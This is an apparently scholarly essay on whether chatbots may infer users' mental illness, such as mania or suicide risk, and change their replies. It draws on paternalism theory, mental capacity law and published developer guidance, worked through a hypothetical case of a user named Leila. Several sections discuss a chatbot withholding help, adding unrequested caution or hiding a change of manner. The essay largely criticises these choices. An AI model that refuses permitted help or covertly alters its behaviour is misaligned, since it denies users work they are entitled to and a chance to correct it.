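Some mental states impair choice, but they don't impair every choice. Feinberg points out that many people with a mental illness keep their intellectual abilities entirely intact. He lists factors that can make a choice less than perfectly voluntary, including fatigue, depression, mania, pain and time pressure, and concludes that hardly any real choice is free of all of them. Some of these factors don't always impair a choice. A headache might cloud someone's judgment about a contract, but it is a good reason to take an aspirin, and a little tiredness can calm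 a nervous person enough to think clearly. The argument therefore holds only if the user's state impairs the particular decision they are making.

A flag for a mental state is weaker evidence of impaired judgment than it looks. Flags for rare states are often wrong, and a user can be in the flagged state and still decide competently. Suppose a flag for mania has a 12% chance of being right, and half of people in a manic episode can't properly weigh a large investment. The chance that mania has impaired a flagged user's decision about such an investment is then only 6%.

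The premise about small interventions is also too weak to support the argument. A helpline banner can prevent a death, but it matters how often it does, and the evidence on that is poor. People also disagree about what counts as harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float is wrong about a fact, whereas a man who jumps because he prizes spontaneity has unusual values. Tom, who wanted at 3 a.m. to put all his savings into a friend's start-up, might believe that the company can't fail. If he instead knows that it probably will and prefers the gamble, it is much less clear that stopping him would prevent a harm.

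Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without a moral principle that permits interfering with people whose choices are impaired. Soft paternalism is the most widely accepted such principle.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines an official who sees someone about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, the official may seize the person and turn them back. Mill thinks this hardly infringes their liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires", and the person doesn't want to fall into the river.

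Mill allows much less interference when the danger is uncertain. He argues that only the person crossing the bridge can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so others may warn them but not stop them. He makes an exception for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Severe mania seems to fit this exception.

The example justifies less intervention by chatbots than it might appear to. Mill's official uses force because there is no time to speak, whereas a chatbot is already in a conversation and can nearly always give a warning. The official also knows that the bridge is unsafe and can be nearly certain that the pedestrian does not want to fall. With Tom, the chatbot can see that the investment is risky, but it has to guess whether he is too excited to reflect, and it could easily be wrong.

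Feinberg built a general theory from examples like this. Hard paternalism allows interference with competent adults even when their choices are fully voluntary. Soft paternalism allows it only when a choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or when temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. Feinberg defends the soft version, which he thinks is barely paternalism because its purpose is to protect people from choices that aren't really theirs.

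A hard paternalist has little need to infer a user's mental state. If the danger alone justifies stepping in, whether the user is manic or merely reckless matters only as a clue to how badly things might go. The usual objection is that people have authority over their own lives. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg's view that a life someone risks through rashness is still their own, and that this is reason enough to let them decide. A company that accepts this view has to show that a user's choice may not be voluntary before it steps in, so it has to rely on the inference.

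### Is a probable impairment enough?

For Feinberg, the more serious, likely and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice has to be before others should leave it alone. If someone is about to spread cherry jam on their toast thinking it is strawberry, nobody should stop them by force. But if they are sprinkling arsenic on their eggs, anyone nearby should step in and find out whether they know what they are doing. On this view, even a fairly small chance of impairment could justify questioning the sleepless driver who thinks he is invincible, because a crash could kill him.

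Feinberg also asks when statistics alone justify presuming that a choice is not voluntary. If a police officer sees a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe, the officer may stop him, because almost nobody would do that in their right mind. Evidence can overturn the presumption, and the man should not have to prove himself sane. But Feinberg thinks that few kinds of act support such a presumption, and that suicide is not one of them, because people end their lives for such varied reasons. He argues that when it is justified to interfere with a suicidal person, the reason is that death is grave and irrevocable, not that the person is probably irrational.

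Flags use statistics differently from Feinberg's presumption about the axe, which rests on what the man is doing and would apply to anyone who did it. A flag for mania rests on how someone writes, and could lead a chatbot to question one user's investment while it helps another with exactly the same plan. Plenty of healthy people make foolish investments, so Tom's plan alone doesn't justify presuming that his choice is not his own. Nearly all the evidence for that would have to come from the flag.

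Soft paternalism therefore gives a chatbot fairly wide permission to check whether a user's choice is voluntary, but very little to override that choice. The user must also be able to pass the check. In Feinberg's example, a drunk man agrees to a dangerous proposal. Others may delay him until morning, but if he agrees again when sober and fully informed, they must let him go ahead.

This works well when someone is drunk or having one bad night, but less well for mania. A manic episode can last for weeks, so Tom may be just as ill and just as keen the next morning. Making him wait until the episode ends would amount to refusing him, especially if he denies that he is having one. Feinberg doesn't say how long a temporary intervention may last when the suspected impairment has no obvious end.

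### Quong on negative judgments

According to Turner's *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024), the political philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks paternalism is wrong because the paternalist acts on a negative judgment of someone's ability to pursue their own interests, and so fails to treat them as a free and equal citizen. Other reasons can outweigh this wrong and justify the intervention, but it still counts against intervening.

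This account explains why a mild intervention can still offend. Quong rejects the definition of paternalism as a limit on liberty. If a company shows a user a gentle warning because it thinks she can't manage her own life, it has already made the judgment he objects to. If paternalism were wrong only because it limits liberty, the warning would be harmless, since she could ignore it and do everything she could do before. The man who was told to see a doctor about the effects of a single drink lost very little, but he still found the reply infantilizing.

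The company can judge users in the sense Quong means, even if its classifier can't, because the company decides which messages should count as evidence that a user can't cope. Some interventions also express less judgment than others. The banner on Claude.ai implies little about the person reading it, since it appears to novelists and worried relatives as well as to people in despair. An instruction to stop taking a particular user's theories seriously implies much more about that user.

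Turner argues that Quong's account is mistaken, because it is hard to see how acting on a well-supported belief could be wrong just because the belief is unflattering. Everyone makes errors of judgment, so pointing one out doesn't imply that a person lacks the ability to run their life. Above all, people have equal moral status even if they are not equally good at making decisions. Turner thinks the real danger is to social status, because others who see someone treated as incompetent may respect that person less. *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* (Volberg, 2015) objects that Quong's account would place impossible demands on people if they also have a duty to reduce wrongdoing.

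Turner's criticism is persuasive when the judgment is correct. Telling a man who hasn't slept for two nights that he is in no condition to drive does not make him anyone's inferior. The criticism is less reassuring when the company has poor evidence, since Turner defends only justified judgments. The point about social status also suggests that it matters a good deal who sees an intervention. A private question to a student is less likely to damage their standing than an alert to their teachers.

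Quong and Turner also disagree about whether it is better to treat everyone alike. Quong thinks general paternalistic policies can be disrespectful because they ignore differences between people. Turner thinks ignoring those differences is more respectful, because a general rule stigmatises nobody in particular. If a chatbot warned everyone about putting all their savings into one company, it would annoy many sensible users without judging any of them. Warning only those who seemed manic would annoy fewer people, but the chatbot would be judging each person it warned. Turner's view seems stronger here, because a chatbot may have only a few hours of messages to go on, while a close friend can draw fine distinctions from years of acquaintance.

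### Two standards of decision-making capacity

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 starts from the assumption that a person has capacity. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity, and others may not treat someone as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help. According to the Act's official notes, these steps could include finding a setting where the person is comfortable or bringing in an expert to help them express their views.

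Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that the test for mental capacity applies to a specific decision at a particular time. The test is whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who can't decide a complex financial question but can choose what to buy at the local shop. If a person lacks capacity, others may decide for them in their best interests.

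Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interprets this as ruling out three grounds for taking away someone's right to decide: a diagnosis, a decision with bad consequences, and poor decision-making skills. The last of these applies directly to the British test, which relies on decision-making skills. The committee argues that people apply such tests in a discriminatory way and wrongly presume that they can assess "the inner-workings of the human mind".

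| | Mental Capacity Act | UN committee |
|---|---|---|
| The person has a diagnosis | Doesn't settle the question | Doesn't settle the question |
| The decision is unwise | Not enough to show incapacity | No ground for overriding it |
| The person can't understand or weigh the decision | Others may decide for them | Others must support them in deciding |
| What others should follow | The person's best interests | The best interpretation of the person's will and preferences |

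A chatbot that correctly identified bipolar disorder would therefore settle nothing under either standard. The Act would still require someone to find out whether the person could make this decision now, after receiving help with it. Even in a crisis, the committee would ask what the person wants and what support they need. It also insists on "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

The committee's position faces a serious difficulty when a person's will and preferences conflict. Someone in a severe psychotic episode may want to stay alive but also want to jump from a balcony because they believe they can fly. Following their most recent wish could kill them. The committee's answer applies only when others have made significant efforts and still can't work out what the person wants, and a chatbot has little time for such efforts. Even so, the committee has not softened its demands, and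 has recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship and every form of substituted decision-making (reproduced in International Disability Alliance, 2025).

Neither standard was written for chatbots, and little of what chatbots do amounts to deciding for someone. The committee defines substituted decision-making broadly. A correction to the General comment joined the parts of the definition with "or", so taking away a person's legal capacity for a single decision is enough. But Tom keeps his legal capacity when a chatbot refuses to help him, and he can still send the money.

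The two standards give different answers about Maya, who asked a chatbot to alert her sister if she became manic. Under the Act's approach, her instruction could reasonably take effect when she lost capacity. The committee says the person should choose the trigger and write it into the instruction, and that it should not depend on an assessment of mental capacity. Maya could choose three consecutive nights with less than four hours' sleep, for example, so the chatbot would not have to judge her competence. But the committee also says people must be able to end a support arrangement at any time, so Maya might still be free to cancel hers in June.

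### Can a belief wrong someone?

So far the possible wrong has involved an action, even if only showing a message. Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, argue that one person can wrong another just by believing something about them. In their main example, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months goes to a reception and doesn't drink, but a guest spills wine on his sleeve. At home, his wife smells it and concludes that he has relapsed.

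Her conclusion is understandable given his history, but it hurts him. An apology for failing to ask more questions, or for letting her suspicion show, would not satisfy him if she still believed he had been drinking. Basu and Schroeder infer that the belief itself wrongs him. Someone with bipolar disorder who has been well for years could feel the same when their good mood makes people suspect a relapse.

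Presuming someone unwell can wrong them even when the statistical evidence is good. The historian John Hope Franklin belonged to a Washington club whose members were nearly all white and whose staff were nearly all black. Another member mistook him for staff. The belief was statistically likely to be true, but many people think it wronged him.

Basu and Schroeder think that the amount of evidence a belief needs depends partly on the moral stakes. Evidence that would justify believing it will rain may be too weak to justify believing that a husband has relapsed. They argue that apologizing for a belief that met every standard of evidence would make little sense, so they don't conclude that a perfectly reasonable belief can still wrong someone.

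One objection is that people can't control their beliefs, which follow only the evidence, so their beliefs can't wrong anyone. Basu and Schroeder reply that people's interests and motives affect what they conclude and how much evidence they demand. The objection is weaker still against a company, which deliberately chooses the threshold at which its system flags someone. On the other hand, a classifier's estimate that a user has a 12% chance of being manic is not a conclusion that they are manic. A system or reviewer that then records the user as manic goes far beyond the evidence.

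Many philosophers deny that beliefs in themselves can wrong anyone, and *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues that examples like the husband's are misleading. But Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, separates the claim that beliefs can wrong people from the claim that moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs. A company could accept only the second claim and still have a reason to demand strong evidence before it labels someone mentally ill. It should also consider what other people will believe. Even if software has no beliefs in the relevant sense, Maya's sister will probably believe an alert that Maya is manic.

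### Discounting what people say

Once others think someone is ill, they may stop taking that person's word for things. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argue that ill people are especially vulnerable to this, because others tend to assume that illness makes them confused or emotional.

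People who are unwell often say they are fine, so it is not unjust to treat a user's denial as only weak evidence that they are well. But a denial would be evidence of mania only if manic people denied being manic more often than well people did. If a chatbot simply assumes this, users can say nothing to show that they are well.

The injustice may be worse when the doubt spreads to other subjects. A woman whom a system has flagged as psychotic may tell a chatbot that her landlord enters her flat while she is out. She may be right, but if the chatbot answers only with advice about paranoia, she gets no help with changing the lock or collecting evidence. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that police officers and social workers should give complaints and statements from disabled people the same weight as anyone else's. Her claim can still be doubted under that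 standard, but only for a reason besides the diagnosis.

### When silence is disrespectful

People don't usually show respect for a friend in danger by saying nothing. If the friend asks for a bread recipe, adds that everyone would be better off without them, and gets only the recipe in reply, they may reasonably conclude that nobody read the message or that nobody cared. A company that ignored such messages for fear of being paternalistic would be treating the user's words as unimportant.

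Feinberg makes a similar point about a diner who refuses to believe that the salt on his table is really arsenic. The diner is stubborn and may be partly to blame for his mistake, but he hasn't chosen to die, and Feinberg calls letting him die "an odd way of showing respect" for his autonomy. Someone about to step off a balcony because they believe they can fly hasn't chosen to die either.

People might also agree to some interference in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that, since anyone can become depressed, everyone would accept short interventions against suicide to find out whether depression was the cause and to try to treat it. This is a good argument for asking a suicidal user about their safety. It is a much weaker argument for asking a user about mania, because most people would probably not agree to answer questions about their sanity whenever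 they were unusually happy.

This defence of concern is strongest when the concern is expressed openly and the person has a chance to answer. A friend might say, "You've hardly slept and you're about to sign something big. Are you all right?" The friend gives the evidence without drawing a conclusion, and the person can explain that they have just finished a night shift. Quong would still object a little, because the question implies some doubt about the person's judgment, but that seems acceptable if they might be in serious danger.

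Asking someone whether they are unwell becomes more objectionable if the asker keeps repeating the question after a good answer. A husband who has been sober for eight months would have a fair complaint if his wife asked him every evening whether he had been drinking, even if she never concluded that he had.

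## Which changes in an assistant's behaviour can be justified

A chatbot that suspects a user is unwell can say so or stay silent. It can also add a fact, stop complimenting the user, ask a question, withhold part of its help, or change its manner without mentioning the change. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules about some of these choices.

### What the developers have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2025 OpenAI revised it to cover possible signs of delusion and mania, and indirect signs of suicide risk. The relevant section has "root" authority, so neither developers nor users can override it.

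In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern and offers crisis help, but names no shop. Another user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts. The approved reply gently asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related to the user's thoughts, but if the user also sounds stressed, it suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust. A third user, who feels incredible and close to universal truths after two nights without sleep, wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply points out the lack of sleep and the possible impulsiveness, and recommends rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one. It lists no flights and doesn't say outright that the assistant has decided not to look for any.

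OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. On 29 October the company reorganised the document around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and another is care for the circumstances of those affected.

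In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, for instance before they send an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. The 2025 Iceland reply fits this guidance poorly because it was written as if the user had already decided against the trip.

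Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic relies more on describing a character than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic gives more specific instructions in its *System Prompts*. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, says that if someone seems to be "unknowingly experiencing" symptoms such as mania or psychosis, Claude should avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved, share its concerns openly, and perhaps suggest a professional or a trusted person. Anthropic adds that reasonable disagreements with Claude don't count as detachment from reality. This is a valuable safeguard for healthy people with unusual theories, who might otherwise seem more ill the longer they argued.

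The same prompt instructs Claude to express concern and offer resources when it suspects a crisis, and to avoid safety assessment questions. Under Spring Health's test VERA-MH, by contrast, a chatbot should ask about suicide risk. Clinicians also disagree about which replies are desirable. Those who rated replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Most tests have concentrated on emergencies, as OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges, so there is less evidence about users who may or may not be ill.

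### A resignation at 4 a.m.

Suppose Leila tells a chatbot at 4 a.m. that she has slept three hours a night for a week and feels wonderful. She asks for help with a resignation letter and a plan for putting her savings into a new business. The message fits mania, but an excited founder could send it too. The letter has no effect until she sends it, and she could write one herself in ten minutes, but the plan involves money she may never get back.

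The simplest policy is to treat every adult alike, so the chatbot writes Leila's letter and plan as it would for anyone else. The company avoids misjudging her mental state by not judging it at all, and adults are entitled to take bad risks. The policy allows separate rules for children, such as the protections OpenAI applies to users who say at sign-up that they are under 18. But it is unclear what treating adults alike requires. Leila mentioned her sleep, and the chatbot could raise it with her under this policy if it did the same for everyone who wrote the same words. To rule out that reply, the company would have to make the chatbot ignore part of her message, which a friend helping with the letter probably wouldn't do.

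Alternatively, the chatbot could respond to the plan and its risks without inferring Leila's mental state. It would draft the letter and point out that an employer may not let her withdraw a resignation. It would work out how long she could live on the money she had left if the business earned nothing, and suggest sending the letter after a proper night's sleep, because too little sleep impairs anyone's decisions. This reply would be suitable whether Leila was manic, exhausted or healthy.

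The policy's weakness is that if Leila is manic, she, like Tom, may be just as keen in the morning, and the chatbot will never have suggested that she see a doctor. The policy also involves more judgment than it seems to, since the chatbot mentions her sleep partly because it may be affecting her.

A third policy adapts the reply to the chance that Leila is ill and to what she stands to lose, making each change only if that chance is high enough to justify it. If about one in five people who would send her message were manic (an invented figure), adding a sentence of concern would easily be justified, but refusing to help would be much harder to defend. This policy makes the best use of the evidence if the chatbot's estimates are reliable. They may not be, since the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test were highly confident even about the emergencies they missed. Leila could also guess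 why the chatbot had become cautious and not mention her sleep next time. The chatbot would then lack its best evidence, even in a later conversation in which she needed help.

The chatbot could also ask Leila before it adapts. It might mention how little she has slept, and ask whether she feels tired and whether anyone close to her has noticed a change. She might explain that she has newborn twins, or that her husband is worried. Asking lets her correct a mistake before it affects the help she gets. However, asking also reveals the suspicion, and mania can take away the insight she would need to answer accurately.

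In its section on illicit requests, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told the assistant never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That rule makes sense when a dishonest user could get help by lying. Leila has less reason to lie if the chatbot will help with the letter whatever she says. So the chatbot should probably draft the letter, explain which steps she can't undo, and ask one question openly. The estimate of how likely she is to be ill then matters mainly for what the chatbot does next, such as recommending that she speak to a doctor.

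### Three changes to the case

The four policies diverge further when Leila adds something.

| Policy | She discloses bipolar disorder | She says she is well | She is writing fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every adult alike | No change | No change | Writes the scene |
| Respond to content only | Still discusses the plan, and the illness if she asks | No change | Writes the scene |
| Adapt to inferred vulnerability | Shows more concern and suggests contacting her clinician | Shows slightly less concern | Writes the scene, but watches for real details |
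| Ask first | Asks how she wants it to use this information | Accepts the answer and helps | Asks only if the story seems real |

This example uses invented numbers to show how much each statement should matter. It starts from the one-in-five chance that she is manic, which is odds of 1 to 4. If 40% of manic people who send this message also disclose bipolar disorder, and only 4% of the others do, her disclosure multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the chance of mania from 20% to about 71%. If 70% of the manic users and 90% of the others say they are well when asked, her saying so lowers the chance only from 20% to about 16%.

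The disclosure justifies more concern about tonight's decision, but it also shows that Leila knows things about her illness that the chatbot doesn't. She may have a doctor, a treatment plan and years of practice at spotting an episode. If she writes that she thinks she is becoming manic and wants help to avoid doing anything rash, she is no longer "unknowingly" ill, and the chatbot can help her do that. It could draft the letter and suggest that her sister keep it for a fortnight. The disclosure doesn't justify extra caution when she asks for a spreadsheet formula, although the experiments on disclosure suggest that models may be more cautious there too.

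If she says she is well, that is only weak evidence that she is, but asking again would add even less. The chatbot should accept her answer for the purpose of the conversation and continue explaining the risks of the plan. If she later writes that her colleagues are plotting against her, that would be a new reason for concern.

If Leila is a novelist and the sleepless founder is her character, no savings are at risk and a warning would be pointless. Models still have trouble with some fiction. In August 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better than older ones to obvious crises, but sometimes had trouble with creative writing and role play about suicide.

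A letter can also be usable even if its author calls it fiction. If the story contains Leila's real manager and bank balance, the chatbot could ask whether she plans to send the letter, but it has no reason to ask about a scene with invented names.

### Comparing the kinds of change

The chatbot's behaviour matters more than the choice of policy. A mild response to a doubtful inference can be easier to defend than a severe response to a well-supported one. The table compares seven changes the chatbot might make for Leila.

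| Change | Can she reverse it? | Can she see it? | Can she challenge it? | Good for her if she is well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added information | Yes, by ignoring it | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Less flattery | Partly, by asking for a warmer tone | Perhaps not | With difficulty | Usually |
| A question | Yes, by declining to answer | Yes | Yes | Usually, if it comes only once |
| A slower pace | Yes, unless she misses a deadline | Only if the chatbot explains it | If she can see it | Sometimes |
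| Withheld help | Only by going elsewhere | Not always | Only if she gets a reason | Rarely |
| Hidden change of manner | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Lasting record | Only if she can delete it | Often not | Only if she can see it | Rarely |

Adding information is the easiest change to justify because Leila still gets everything she asked for. A reduction in flattery is hard to notice, but that matters less because nobody has a strong claim to inflated praise. If the chatbot would normally have called her business plan brilliant, its normal behaviour needs correcting. Coldness is harder to justify because a chatbot that becomes curt on suspicion of mania punishes her for a mood she may have good reason to enjoy.

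The chatbot could slow down by drafting her resignation letter tonight and waiting to give instructions for moving her money until she has checked the figures. That is reasonable if it explains the delay and she can insist on having the instructions now. Otherwise the delay amounts to a refusal. Withholding help is easiest to defend when the help is dangerous whoever receives it, as with instructions for suicide. Withholding a resignation letter is harder to defend because the letter isn't dangerous in that way.

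Of the possible changes in an assistant's behaviour, saving a note to memory can affect the most conversations. OpenAI's October 2026 revision added a subsection on how memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. "Slept three hours a night in the first week of May" is a dated record of what Leila said and will soon stop mattering, whereas "Probably manic" is a guess that could affect replies for years. Outsiders can't easily check which kind of note a company allows. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praises Anthropic for publishing current and past prompts, but reports that, according to Claude, further instructions, including notes on memory, are not in the published text.

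### Hidden or open

A company might hide a change in its chatbot's manner out of kindness. If the chatbot announced that the change was due to concern about the user's mental state, someone who fears surveillance could take this as proof that they are being watched. A healthy user might feel insulted or begin to doubt themselves, as some users did when they found the long conversation reminder. If the new manner is only a little calmer, announcing the change could do more harm than the change itself.

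But hiding it takes away the user's chance to correct a wrong inference, which is their best protection against one. Leila can't explain about her twins if she doesn't know that her sleep has changed the reply. If she finds out later, she has a reason to distrust every earlier answer, including the good ones.

Both companies favour openness in principle. Anthropic told Claude to share its concerns openly. OpenAI said in its 2025 Model Spec that the assistant must not "quietly apply" instructions that materially change its reply in a way that misleads the user, unless the instructions are explicitly confidential. It also promised ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour. This promise is one of the red-line principles that Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the 2026 version.

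Some of their rules are less open. The same Claude prompt includes the idea that "saying less and giving shorter replies is safer" if a conversation feels risky or off. A user who receives a short reply for that reason would have no way to know. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new guidance is that models should preferably work context in silently or naturally where possible. This is sensible when the context is that the user is a nurse who needs no explanation of blood pressure, but much less so when it is a suspicion that the user is psychotic.

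A chatbot can't announce every choice it makes about tone, and most users wouldn't want it to. It should be open when a user gets less than they asked for, or when the reason is a judgment about their mind that they would probably dispute. It can do this without giving a diagnosis. For example, it can tell Leila that it has left out the steps for moving her savings because she has slept so little this week, and that she can ask for them anyway. She then knows both the evidence and its consequence, and can dispute either. With someone frightened of surveillance, it could respond to the fear without endorsing the belief or describing any monitoring.

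### Making the safer behaviour the default

Some of these changes don't require inferring anyone's mental state if the company makes them for everybody. A chatbot that never flatters doesn't have to identify the users whom flattery would harm. If it tells everyone who resigns without a new job which steps they can't undo, Leila gets the warning whether or not she is manic. The guidance on false premises could also make inference unnecessary for some delusions, because a chatbot shouldn't agree with any user that newscasters can read people's thoughts.

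Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 contains several defaults of this kind. On financial decisions, Claude provides the relevant facts rather than confident recommendations. When someone asks about suicide for research or general information, Claude ends its answer by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support if the person is struggling. A student who asks many questions about suicide statistics could see that note after every answer.

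The burden of a default depends on how many people receive it. Suppose that a million users ask for resignation letters, and that 1,000 of them are manic. A warning that takes ten seconds to read would take them about 2,800 hours in total. If it leads one in 50 of the manic users to wait, it helps 20 people, at about 140 hours of reading for each. That seems worthwhile if even a few of them keep their jobs or savings. Making everyone wait a day for the letter would not be worthwhile, because it would also delay 999,000 people who weren't manic. People also stop reading warnings they see constantly, including the people who need them.

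Anthropic faced a similar trade-off when it trained models to disagree more, because a model that challenges more mistaken users is also less pleasant for users who are right. It gave its models older real conversations to continue and checked whether they corrected replies that had been too agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, corrected course 37% of the time, compared with 10% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic had not selected them for bad replies. Users sometimes found the pushback excessive, so Anthropic reduced it in Opus.

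A default burdens users less if they can change it. A novelist could ask for an enthusiastic collaborator, and a founder could turn off reminders about risk. A manic user could also turn off those reminders, and might be especially inclined to do so. OpenAI avoided that problem by giving its rule on delusions and mania root authority, so users can't opt out of it. An adjustable setting seems better for flattery and risk warnings, because a firm rule would burden everyone to help a small group.

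Defaults can't replace every inference. It would be absurd to tell each of the million users who resign that they should see a doctor about mania, and little better to show them all a suicide helpline. To suggest medical help when a user might need it, a chatbot has to single that user out. Better defaults would let it save that judgment for cases like Leila's, where a week of missed sleep gives it something specific to ask about.
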